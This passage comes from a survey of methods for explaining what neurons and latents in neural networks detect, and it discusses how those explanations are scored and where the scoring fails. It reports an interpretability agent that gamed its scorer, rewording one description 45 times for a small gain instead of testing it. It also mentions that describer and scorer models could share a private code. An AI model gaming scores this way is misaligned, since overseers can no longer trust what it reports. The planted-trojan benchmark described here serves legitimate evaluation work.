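The inputs that most activate a neuron also don't show what suppresses it. Hesse and colleagues looked for suppressing concepts by minimising a unit's value, but Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, doubt that this is informative in later layers. ReLU sets all negative values to zero, so there is little reason for the inputs that produce the most negative values to be meaningful. In their experiment, people could learn to predict a unit's most suppressing images from its most activating ones in the first layer of InceptionV1, but not in later layers.

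Instead of using the images that give a unit its lowest value, they look for images that excite and suppress it at the same time. For a banana detector, a photograph of a duck's bill would be more useful than the lowest-value image, because the bill resembles a banana and something has to stop the detector from responding to it. For a unit thought to detect curves, they found photographs with an exciting curve in one place and a suppressing curve in another. They caution that superposition can produce the same mixture in images unrelated to what the unit detects.

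### Carrying the method over to words

Words can't be changed gradually as images can, since there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". Earlier attempts to apply activation maximisation to text forced the result to be a real word. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped this requirement. BERT represents each word as a list of 768 numbers before processing it, and they let the loop produce any mixture of the lists for the words in BERT's vocabulary. They used no penalty.

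For 924 neurons, the artificial inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. Of all the words in the vocabulary, the best one for each neuron produced an average of only 1.3. However, the artificial inputs didn't resemble any word. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, compared with 0.67 between "sofa" and "couch" and 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For one neuron in the first layer, the nearest words were "triple", "slightest" and "serie". In 99.7 percent of cases, the word nearest to the artificial input wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

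Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT don't represent words. They call their artificial inputs "maximally faithful" because nothing restricted the search, but they acknowledge that these inputs may be adversarial. A neuron's response to a mixture that BERT never receives may be weak evidence of its role when BERT reads real text. The researchers also optimised one word at a time, so they couldn't have found a neuron that responds to a phrase.

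The method worked better on groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, the researchers selected the neurons that the word activated most, relative to each neuron's highest activation on any word, and searched for an input that activated the whole group. The word nearest to the result was the original word in 67 percent of cases with groups of 250 neurons, but never with groups of 10. This shows that the method can recover a word, but only from neurons that the researchers had selected using that word.

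### A benchmark with planted triggers

A search method is easier to judge when the right answer is already known. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* describes a benchmark in which researchers trained an image classifier to make 12 specific mistakes, known as trojans. Each trojan has a trigger, such as a fork, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer, such as "cicada".

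Four of the triggers were small patches pasted onto an image, such as a smiley face. Another four were styles that changed the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans. The last four were objects that occurred naturally in photographs, and the researchers planted these by relabelling some training photographs that already contained them. The patches and styles caused the intended mistake in 82 to 100 percent of test images, and the natural objects did so in 31 to 43 percent.

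Nine tools then tried to reconstruct the triggers without any images that contained them. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its pictures per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5 percent of the time. Another 100 people saw pictures from all nine tools. The table gives the percentage who chose correctly for three of the triggers and the average over all 12.

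| How the tool made its pictures | Smiley | Strawberry | Fork | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised the output neuron, building the image from waves | 12 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Maximised the output neuron, drawing the image with a small network | 97 | 1 | 83 | 37 |
| Maximised hidden neurons, drawing the image with a small network | 31 | 3 | 39 | 24 |
| Made patches by changing activations inside an image generator | 62 | 10 | 98 | 47 |
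| Made patches by retraining the generator | 71 | 69 | 1 | 42 |
| Used artificial patches to find similar natural ones | 34 | 9 | 71 | 39 |
| All nine tools together | 70 | 35 | 88 | 49 |

The first two rows maximise the same output neurons but differ in how they construct the image. That difference alone raised the share of people who recognised the smiley from 12 to 97 percent. Two ways of using an image generator gave opposite results for the strawberry and the fork. The benchmark's explanation is that "different tools enforce different priors", and it recommends using several tools at once. The combined pictures had the highest average, though not by a significant margin.

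No tool helped people recognise the style triggers reliably. Pictures of hidden neurons were also less helpful than pictures of the output neuron, even though the researchers chose the ten hidden neurons that contributed most to the wrong answer. One of their explanations is that the network detects a trigger through many neurons together, so an accurate picture of one neuron might not look like the trigger.

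The researchers gave 16 attribution methods an easier task, using images that contained the patches. For two networks, they measured how well each method's map matched the patch's position. Only occlusion consistently did better than a simple edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. Five others did modestly better on average. The researchers conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less", but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because one measures the correlation between a map and a patch and the other measures how often people recognise an object.

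The benchmark may overstate how well the synthesis tools work. Trojans are unusually strong associations, so real mistakes are probably harder to find, and people choose from a list of eight options instead of having to think of "fork" themselves. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) removed the list for four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), so entrants had to name them from their own results. The competition's organisers regard finding planted triggers as a basic sanity check for interpretability tools.

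### Searching a list of concepts

A method that searches a concept inventory avoids artificial inputs. Network Dissection, for example, compares a neuron with every concept in a labelled dataset and returns

the concept C in the inventory with the highest IoU(neuron, C),

where IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap between the neuron's active regions and the labelled ones.

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended this to combinations of concepts. They studied 512 units in a scene classifier, using 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours as the basic concepts. They counted a unit as active at the 0.5 percent of image positions where its activation was highest. The table gives their results for unit 483.

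| Description | IoU |
|---|---|
| Blue | 0.006 |
| River | 0.08 |
| Water | 0.14 |
| Water or river | 0.15 |
| (Water or river) and not blue | 0.16 |

Network Dissection would label this unit "water". The longer description suggests the unit responds to water that isn't blue, but even that description accounts for only a small part of the overlap.

There are too many combinations of concepts to test them all. If each step adds a concept with "and", "or" or "and not", there are about 12 billion ways to write a description with three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore keep the ten best descriptions at each step and extend only those, so they test about 67,000 candidates for descriptions of up to three concepts. This search can miss a good combination whose parts score badly on their own.

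Allowing descriptions of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was inevitable, because the search still includes every shorter description. But some of the longer descriptions are clearly better. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Allowing ten concepts raised the score to 0.17, with a description that included tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excluded football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports fields more generally.

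### When the right concept isn't on the list

A search over a fixed inventory of concepts always returns the one with the highest score, even if none is right. Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best description was "cradle or bus or fire escape". They looked at the images and concluded that it detects vertical rails, which all three objects have. "Vertical rails" wasn't in the inventory, so the search could not have returned it.

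The description alone doesn't reveal this. Mu and Andreas decided that another unit, whose best description was "operating room or castle or bathroom", was polysemantic. Both descriptions join three apparently unrelated things with "or". To tell the two cases apart, a person had to look for a shared feature, finding rails in the first and nothing similar in the second. Mu and Andreas judged 31 percent of a sample of 128 units to be polysemantic, but the things that some of these units detect may share a feature that nobody noticed.

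Mu and Andreas also studied a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier research had shown that such networks often rely on how many words the sentences share, so Mu and Andreas added word overlap to the inventory. The search then found a unit that responds to high overlap. This discovery was useful, but it depended on someone having already suspected the shortcut.

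The clearest case comes from Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. Their method, INVERT, needs only a label for each image, not marked regions. It scores a concept by taking every possible pair of one image with the concept and one without, and calculating

AUC = (pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation) / (all pairs).

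If a neuron's activations are 5, 3 and 1 on inputs with the concept and 2 and 0 on inputs without it, the input with the concept has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

INVERT labelled one neuron in an image classifier "African chameleon". Earlier work had shown that such classifiers sometimes rely on Chinese watermarks, which are common in the training photographs for some classes, so the researchers added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text to the probing dataset. INVERT then labelled the neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron was one of the three most important for the class "carton", so the wrong label would have hidden a fault in the classifier.

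### High scores for wrong labels

A missing concept doesn't always lead to a low score. INVERT found the correct class for 73 to 87 percent of output neurons, whose concepts are known, in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19 to 20 percent for Network Dissection. But Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because the researchers had only rectangular boxes around the objects instead of exact outlines. The two methods performed equally or nearly equally on two networks that label individual pixels.

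But the correct class was on the list in all of these tests. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, a perfect pet neuron is on for 100 pets, 50 of them dogs. By the formula above, "dog" has an AUC of 9,900/9,950, or 0.995, because only the other 50 pets lower its score. If "pet" isn't on the list, INVERT could return "dog" with an almost perfect score. Bykov and colleagues noticed that their method tends to choose narrow concepts, so they let the user set a minimum concept size. A larger minimum gives broader labels but usually lowers the AUC.

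INVERT also tests whether the AUC differs significantly from 0.5, which guards against some accidental labels. But at the usual 5 percent level, a neuron with random activations would on average still score significantly above 0.5 for about 37 of the 1,473 concepts in the ImageNet inventory, and the search picks the concept with the highest score.

### Concept induction

If a short inventory is the problem, a much longer one might seem to solve it. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, used a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia. Their method, *concept induction*, gives a reasoning program two sets of images. The positive set contains images on which the neuron reaches at least 80 percent of its highest activation, and the negative set contains those on which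 it reaches at most 20 percent. The program looks for a class, or a combination of classes, that applies to the positive images and not to the negative ones. It scores each candidate by

coverage = (positive images it applies to + negative images it doesn't apply to) / (all images in both sets).

One neuron in a scene classifier had a highest activation of 10.90. Images above 80 percent of that value (8.72) counted as positive, and images below 20 percent (2.18) counted as negative. The best description was "crosswalk", with a coverage of 0.994, but "bushes" came third with 0.993. The neuron was also active on 48 percent of new images of bushes, so the difference in coverage gave little reason to prefer "crosswalk" to "bushes".

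Coverage is the same as accuracy, which performs badly for rare concepts. In this study, for example, the label "plank, casserole" had a coverage of 0.998, but only 4 percent of new images found with those words activated the neuron.

Even with two million classes, the program can't describe every feature a neuron might detect. It uses only the objects that people have marked in an image, matching them by name to classes in the hierarchy. It can generalise from "skyscraper" to "building", but it can't propose a colour, a texture or an arrangement of lines. Dalal and colleagues say that such features probably contribute to the activations and suggest adding them.

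They therefore treat each description as a hypothesis and test it on new photographs from Google Images. A label counts as confirmed if at least 80 percent of the photographs found with it activate the neuron. "Crosswalk" passed with 89 percent, compared with 29 percent for photographs found with other neurons' labels. Of the 64 neurons they analysed, 20 had confirmed labels, and 19 of these also had significantly higher activations on photographs found with their own label than on the others.

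### Confirmed labels and other images

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and dataset. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the statistical test, so the method evidently isn't limited to one network. But confirmation depends only on the target images, so a label can be confirmed even for a neuron that responds to nearly everything.

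| Confirmed label | Target images that activate the neuron | Other images that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% |
| Snowy mountain | 95% | 53% |
| Cars | 98% | 73% |
| Fence | 99% | 78% |

Suppose one image in ten shows a snowy mountain. Of 1,000 images, the snowy-mountain neuron would be active on 95 of the 100 with snowy mountains and about 473 of the other 900, so only about 17 percent of the images that activate it would show a snowy mountain.

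This probably makes the neuron look worse than it is, because "activate" seems to mean any activation above zero. Both studies describe a threshold of 80 percent of the maximum, but their figures don't fit it. In the statistical test, the snowy-mountain neuron was active on 53 percent of the other images, but its median activation on them was 0.23, compared with 5.99 on snowy mountains. If more than half of the other images had passed the 80 percent threshold, their median would have been above it too. A strong activation is therefore much better evidence of a snowy mountain than a weak one.

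"Snowy mountain" was also one of the ten classes that the network learned to recognise, and six of the 32 confirmed neurons have exactly this label. They may all track the class as a whole, or one might respond to snow, another to jagged outlines and a third to blue shadows. Photographs found by searching for "snowy mountain" will usually contain all three features.

### Error margins

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) attaches an *error margin* to each label, which is the percentage of images without the concept that activate the neuron above a chosen threshold. For a neuron labelled "building", the error margin was 72 percent at a threshold of zero, 40 percent at a fifth of the maximum activation and 2 percent at three fifths. Raising the threshold excludes weak responses to other things, but it also excludes some buildings.

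Requiring several neurons to be active at once also lowers the margin. Four neurons responded to skyscrapers, and the table counts any activation above zero.

| Neurons that must all be active | Skyscraper images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99% | 55% |
| 22 and 54 | 97% | 47% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95% | 29% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 81% | 13% |

This supports the idea that the network spreads information about skyscrapers over several neurons, and it gives a monitor a more reliable signal than any single neuron would.

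For a neuron labelled "buffet", the error margin was 12.4 percent, meaning that this share of images without buffets activated the neuron above a fifth of the maximum. The researchers interpret the margin to mean that at most about 12.4 percent of detections are wrong, but the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. If 100 of 10,000 images show a buffet, about 1,225 of the others would activate the neuron this strongly. Even if the neuron responded to every buffet, more than nine in ten detections would be wrong.

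The margins also depend on which other images the researchers use. They calculated the margins from Google photographs and then checked them on ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes. Many margins held or improved, but the one for "buffet" rose from 12.4 to 25.8 percent, and the one for "crosswalk" rose from 6.8 to 16.4 percent at the same threshold. For the crosswalk neuron, the Google comparison included photographs found with words such as "teapot" and "soap dispenser". Photographs of streets without crosswalks would be a harder test, especially since, according to the earlier study, other parts of a road may also activate this neuron.

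## Proposing a concept and testing it on new inputs

A search over a fixed list of concepts can't return "vertical rails" if the list doesn't include it. A language model can write any phrase, so many researchers now ask one to describe what a unit detects. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, call these "open-vocabulary" descriptions. A description may well be wrong, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis. They use it to predict activations on new inputs and compare the predictions with the real values.

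### Describing a neuron and predicting its activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in certain layers of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, set out the procedure:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
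2. Pick the five excerpts that contain the highest activations.
3. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short description.
4. Give GPT-4 the description and some other excerpts without their activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The last step gives the neuron's *simulation score*. Suppose the description is "names of months" and the text is "We left in March, singing". GPT-4 might predict 10 for "March" and 0 for the other five tokens, including the comma. If the real activations are 8 on "March", 1 on "in" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.99. If the neuron also activates at 8 on "singing", the correlation drops to 0.63.

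According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI raised the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise the descriptions based on the neurons' activations on them.

A low score is hard to interpret because the description may be wrong, the neuron may do something that no short phrase captures, or the model making the predictions may apply a good description badly. Lee and colleagues took neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data and repeated the procedure using a weaker model from the GPT-3.5 series to make the predictions. The average score was 0.23. Some of the drop is probably because a few of these neurons had scored high by chance the first time, but the weaker predictor probably contributed too.

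The format of the evidence also matters. OpenAI's prompt put a number after every token, which makes the text hard to follow. Lee and colleagues instead showed the model the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens. This format raised the average score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, but made no reliable difference when GPT-4 wrote them.

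*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) objects to using such scores to measure how interpretable a unit is, because the scores also depend on how well the models write and apply descriptions.

### Descriptions with high scores that fail other tests

A high score isn't easy to interpret either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They took each description to mean that the neuron is active on every input that fits the description and on no others.

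The researchers tested separately whether text that fits the description activates the neuron and whether tokens that activate the neuron fit the description. For the first test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each into a sentence. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fit the description. The researchers checked the results by hand and removed faulty sentences.

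Precision was 0.64, so about a third of the words that fit a description didn't activate its neuron. Recall was 0.50, so half of the tokens that activated a neuron didn't fit its description.

| Description | A sentence that fits it but leaves the neuron inactive | A sentence that activates the neuron but doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | One about groceries on a Thursday | One about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
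| Colour words | One about magenta flowers | One about opening a bakery |
| Reflexive pronouns | "She prepared herself for the interview" | One about twisting a doorknob |

The descriptions still contain a good deal of information. The harmonic mean of precision and recall was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for descriptions paired with neurons at random. The test is also strict, because it counts any activation above zero, however weak, and can give "magenta" as much weight as "red" even though "magenta" rarely appears in ordinary text.

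Huang and colleagues explain how a description can score well and still be wrong. The simulation score in their example uses five top-activating excerpts and five random ones, and samples like this often miss rare inputs that would show the description is wrong. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the five random excerpts will all miss it 99.5 percent of the time, and the description can get a perfect score. Writing a sentence that contains "2001" and running it through the network would reveal the mistake.

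Even a description that predicts every activation wouldn't establish what the network uses the neuron for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Later layers might use it to start the next word with a capital letter or to count sentences.

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a model uses neurons for the concepts their descriptions name. After "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well the relevant description scored and swapped the activations of the highest-ranked ones.

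On most tasks, swapping neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answer no more often than swapping the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Only the neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones. A much simpler method, essentially a two-set comparison, worked far better. It picked neurons that were more active on the relevant words than on the other words in the test sentences. This method had the advantage of using the test sentences themselves, but the result suggests that someone who wants to edit a model would do better to compare activations than to use these descriptions.

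The descriptions could still be right even though the swaps failed. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, and they suggest that the model spreads such information over many neurons. If so, a neuron could track years perfectly and still have no visible effect when changed alone.

### Describing weak activations as well as strong ones

Bills and colleagues showed GPT-4 only the excerpts with the highest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They set each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error) changed on each of 50,000 photographs, and added up the sizes of the changes.

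| Photographs with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 31% |
| 25,000 | 77% |

The top photographs matter more than average. The first 100 make up 0.2 percent of the dataset and account for 1.5 percent of the effect. But one existing method bases its description on only 15 photographs, which ignores almost everything else the neuron does. The measure counts changes in either direction, so part of the total may be small fluctuations that neither help nor harm the network much overall.

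Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron with a weighted sum:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

P is the probability, estimated by SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, that the photograph contains the concept. For example, if the description is "3 × snow + 1 × dog", the predicted activation is 3 for a photograph that certainly shows snow and no dog, 1 for a dog on a sofa, and 4 for a dog in the snow. A weighted sum can be wrong in more ways than a description that names a single concept. If a dog in the snow produced no more activation than snow alone, the sum would be wrong even though both concepts were right.

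To find the weights, the method first fits a weighted sum of all the concepts, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a shorter sum one concept at a time. At each step, it tries the ten unused concepts with the largest weights and keeps the one that most improves the predictions. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would improve the predictions too little.

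Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 activates most strongly on skiing and other snowy scenes, so methods that look only at its highest activations label it a snow neuron. At lower activations, many of the photographs show dogs and similar animals. The neuron may be polysemantic, though dogs and snow are somewhat related in this dataset because it includes dog sleds.

The researchers tested the descriptions on 10,000 photographs they hadn't used to fit the weights. On ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method in the comparison and 0.12 for Network Dissection. A correlation of 0.38 means the predictions account for about 14 percent of the variation in a neuron's activation.

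They also replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and scored the effect on the network's loss. A score of 1 means that the replacement makes no difference, and 0 means that it is no better than always using the neuron's average activation. The weighted sums scored 0.07 and the best earlier method 0.02, so even descriptions that combine several concepts are far too inaccurate to replace the neuron's activations.

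Linear explanations can still only include concepts from a fixed list, which combines the dataset's class names, the labels used by Network Dissection and 6,800 English nouns.

### Making new images from a hypothesis

The photographs in these tests came from the same dataset as the ones used to write the descriptions, so both sets have the same confounds. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests each concept on images created after the concept was proposed. Its method, SIEVE, has three stages.

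In the first stage, the method keeps only neurons with a clear preference, meaning that their 99th-percentile activation across images is at least ten times their median. In the second, it takes the 20 images that most activate each neuron, crops them to the part that activates it, and groups similar crops. A model that matches images with text then picks the two best concepts for each group.

In the third stage, an image generator makes pictures of each concept. The *activation rate* is the share of these pictures on which the neuron activates more strongly than on 99 percent of the original dataset.

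For neuron 162 in one image classifier, the second stage produced two candidate names, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". On new images, the neuron's activation rate was 0.98 for curly coats and 0.26 for beards. The original images couldn't have shown which name was more accurate, because both names fit them.

The method treats 0.26 as a failure, but it is high compared with the original dataset, where only 1 percent of images activated the neuron that strongly. The neuron may respond to a property that small round beards share with curly coats, such as texture. The result is good evidence that "small round beards" is the worse name, but not that beards are irrelevant.

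The activation rate is precision measured on generated images, so it can rule out a name that is mistaken or too broad, but not one that is too narrow. For example, the rate for "curly coat" would be just as high if the neuron responded to anything curly, including rugs and seaweed. Generated images also have confounds. A request for a curly coat may well produce a whole dog, and its eyes, ears or nose could be what activates the neuron.

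Averaged over neurons in ResNet-50, SIEVE's concepts had an activation rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for the best alternative. Much of that advantage comes from discarding every concept whose rate is below the initial average and then recalculating the average. If four concepts had rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the average would rise from 0.55 to 0.85 without any of them becoming a better description. Without this step, SIEVE's average was 73 percent, which is still higher than the alternatives, though SIEVE also excludes neurons without a clear preference.

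Discarding bad names is useful because a wrong name is worse than no name. But the 86 percent figure describes only the remaining names, so it doesn't measure how often the method can name a neuron.

SIEVE also takes its concepts from a fixed list of either about 1,200 or 3,000 entries. It adds a way to refute concepts, but it can't propose new ones.

### Agents that choose their own inputs

An *interpretability agent* is a language model that can run experiments on the network it is studying. It proposes a description of what a unit detects, writes inputs that should or shouldn't activate the unit, looks at the activations and revises the description.

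Parkhamchuk and Payne built such an agent after examining descriptions from Delphi, a widely used program that shows a language model some activating texts and asks once for a description. They judged that Delphi's descriptions failed for 19 of 50 sparse autoencoder latents from the small language model Gemma-2-2B. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven left out the latent's effect on the next word, which explained it better. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or far too long.

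The agent can test a description by writing texts that fit it, texts that don't, pairs that differ only in the supposed concept, and texts designed to prove the description wrong. In one case, a latent activated on texts containing the word "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, and the results suggested that the latent responds to recorded evidence rather than to videos in general. Delphi had described another latent as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to words about television.

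On 27 latents, such an agent did not beat a program that never runs a test, though one would expect it to. The researchers used two of Delphi's scores, which measure how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from its description. In *detection*, the model predicts whether a text activates the latent. In *fuzzing*, it predicts whether marked tokens in a text activate the latent. The researchers also scored descriptions written by human interpretability experts, who had tested prompts and changed the latents' activations.

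| Who wrote the description | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |
| The agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |

The experts' low scores probably reflect flaws in the scoring rather than in their descriptions. For one latent, Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 percent on detection. The human description added that the latent activates on "thus" in "thus far" and on "to" in "to date", and it scored 59 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring model handles such qualifications badly. They also judge the human descriptions to be better, but by criteria that they set themselves and that the experts were trying to meet. They used a small scoring model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might have applied the longer descriptions correctly.

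The agent could see its scores while it worked, which encouraged it to tailor its descriptions to the scorer. On one latent, it tested four theories and then rephrased its description 45 times for a gain of 2 percent, without running another experiment. It rarely used the tool for examining a latent's effect on the output, because describing that effect doesn't improve the scores. A simple script that tried several wordings of a description and kept the one with the highest score did better than both the agent and Delphi.

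Functions with known answers avoid this problem because researchers can compare a description with the truth. Bills and colleagues made a few "neuron puzzles", invented activation patterns with intended meanings. *FIND* (2023) is a larger benchmark of functions for testing interpretability methods. An agent picks inputs, sees the outputs and updates its hypothesis until it can describe the function.

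Agents did better on *FIND* than methods that only receive a fixed set of inputs and outputs, so choosing one's own inputs helps. But the best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. Language models have improved enormously since 2023, so that figure is a poor guide to current agents' ability. Researchers also do not know how closely the functions in *FIND* resemble the units of a trained network, which nobody designed to fit a description.

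### Asking people whether the concept is present

If the describer and the scorer are both language models, they may make the same mistakes. Oikarinen and Weng warn that a description could even be in a code that only the two models can interpret, and still score well. Human raters avoid that risk, but earlier studies mostly showed them only a neuron's top-activating inputs, which tests only recall.

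In *Beyond Top Activations*, a later version of the crowdsourced study described earlier, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) aim to make testing on the full range of inputs affordable. They estimate the correlation between raters' labels and a neuron's activations from a small, deliberately chosen sample of images.

In the 2025 version by Oikarinen and colleagues, the chance of showing raters an image is roughly proportional to

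|standardised activation × standardised estimate that the concept is present|,

where the estimate comes from SigLIP. "Standardised" means measured in standard deviations from the average. Images that contribute a lot to the correlation, whether for or against the description, are therefore the most likely to appear. This way of choosing needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy. Choosing images by activation alone saved less, but still a lot.

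The prior estimate that the researchers combine with the ratings can change the verdict on an image. Suppose that a concept is present in 1 percent of images and that two raters, each wrong 13 percent of the time, both mark it as present in a particular image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are right is

(0.87² × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 0.31.

A majority vote would count the concept as present, although it is probably absent. If a third rater agrees, the probability rises to 0.75. Using these probabilities instead of votes reduced the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five.

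Linear explanations did best in the 2025 comparison, ahead of two methods in which language models write the descriptions. One of these, MAIA, is an agent that can generate and edit images to test possible descriptions. So letting a model choose its own words and experiments didn't guarantee a better description than a good search over a list of concepts. The comparison may slightly favour linear explanations, because they rely on a SigLIP model and one version of the analysis also uses SigLIP to estimate in advance whether a concept is present.

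This kind of evaluation is less biased than showing people the top images, but it tests a description only on the images in the dataset, so it can't distinguish two concepts that always appear together in those images.

### Scoring well without reading the description

An automated score should depend on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked whether it does by looking for simple rules that predict which examples activate a unit without using the description or the words of the text.

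The clearest case is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts descriptions and scores for sparse autoencoder latents. The program gives the scorer texts with some tokens marked. In texts that activate the latent, it marks every token with at least 30 percent of the highest activation. In each of the other texts, it marks a fixed number of tokens, equal to the average number with any activation in the activating texts, rounded up. More tokens have some activation than reach the 30 percent threshold, so the texts that don't activate the latent usually have more marks. For latents from the language model GPT-2 small, these texts averaged 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for activating texts.

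A rule that only counts the marks can exploit this. Given the fixed number, the rule answers "no" when a text has exactly that many marks and "yes" otherwise. Chen measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on activating texts and on the others, so guessing scores 0.5. Over 1,001 scoring runs on 500 latents, the rule reached 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

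The rule has an advantage because it uses the fixed number, which a scorer doesn't see. But a rule that uses only the marks in a run, and gives "yes" for every text with fewer marks than the largest number in that run, reached 0.902 on 500 further latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

OpenAI's simulation scores have a similar weakness. In the published data, each neuron's five most activating excerpts come first, followed by random ones. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for every other token had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 had no access to the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. The comparison shows how much of a score can come from identifying the active excerpts without identifying the words responsible.

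Chen rebuilt the fuzzing texts so that marks followed the same pattern whether or not a text activated the latent. The counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, or chance, while that of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. Llama evidently hadn't relied on the number of marks.

Another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a different cue. The program usually centers each activating text on its highest activation, so the middle token is usually marked. When that token wasn't marked, Gemini accepted the text 24 percentage points less often, compared with 4 points for Llama. Such texts may be harder to judge, but that wouldn't explain why Gemini's acceptance rate fell so much more than Llama's.

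Chen's conclusion is about the absolute level of scores, and Chen doesn't find that published rankings of methods are wrong. A balanced accuracy of 0.84 is not strong support for a description when a rule that counts marks gets 0.97. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule next to every score, and checking that the score falls sharply when the scorer is given a description of a different unit.

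Some scores fall sharply when the descriptions are shuffled. Chen cut texts at random positions, so that the highest activation could be anywhere, and asked Jev, a commercial model, to predict the activations from descriptions of the latents. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about the latents that both models could use.

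Even when a score depends on the description, it may not show that the unit is special. Chen cites two studies in which sparse autoencoders trained on a network with random weights, or given random directions, scored nearly as well as ordinary ones. That fits the finding that random directions in BERT seem as meaningful as its neurons.

### What the describing model can think of

Unlike an inventory, a free-text description can name a concept that nobody listed. How much this helps depends on whether the description is precise enough for a test to refute. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30 percent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the words "related to". One was "mentions of pizza and related food items". If the neuron is active on "mozzarella" but not on "lasagne", it is unclear whether either result counts against the description. Another was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically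 periods", which may or may not include question marks. Researchers have to settle such questions before they can test the description, and they may settle them differently.

The describing model also has to recognize the pattern. One of the latents that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined activates on tokens ending in the letter "u". Delphi described it as "short substrings", because language models process text in chunks and are bad at identifying individual letters. OpenAI points out that a neuron may also represent something people have no word for. Language models learn their vocabulary from people, so they will probably describe such a neuron with the nearest familiar phrase.

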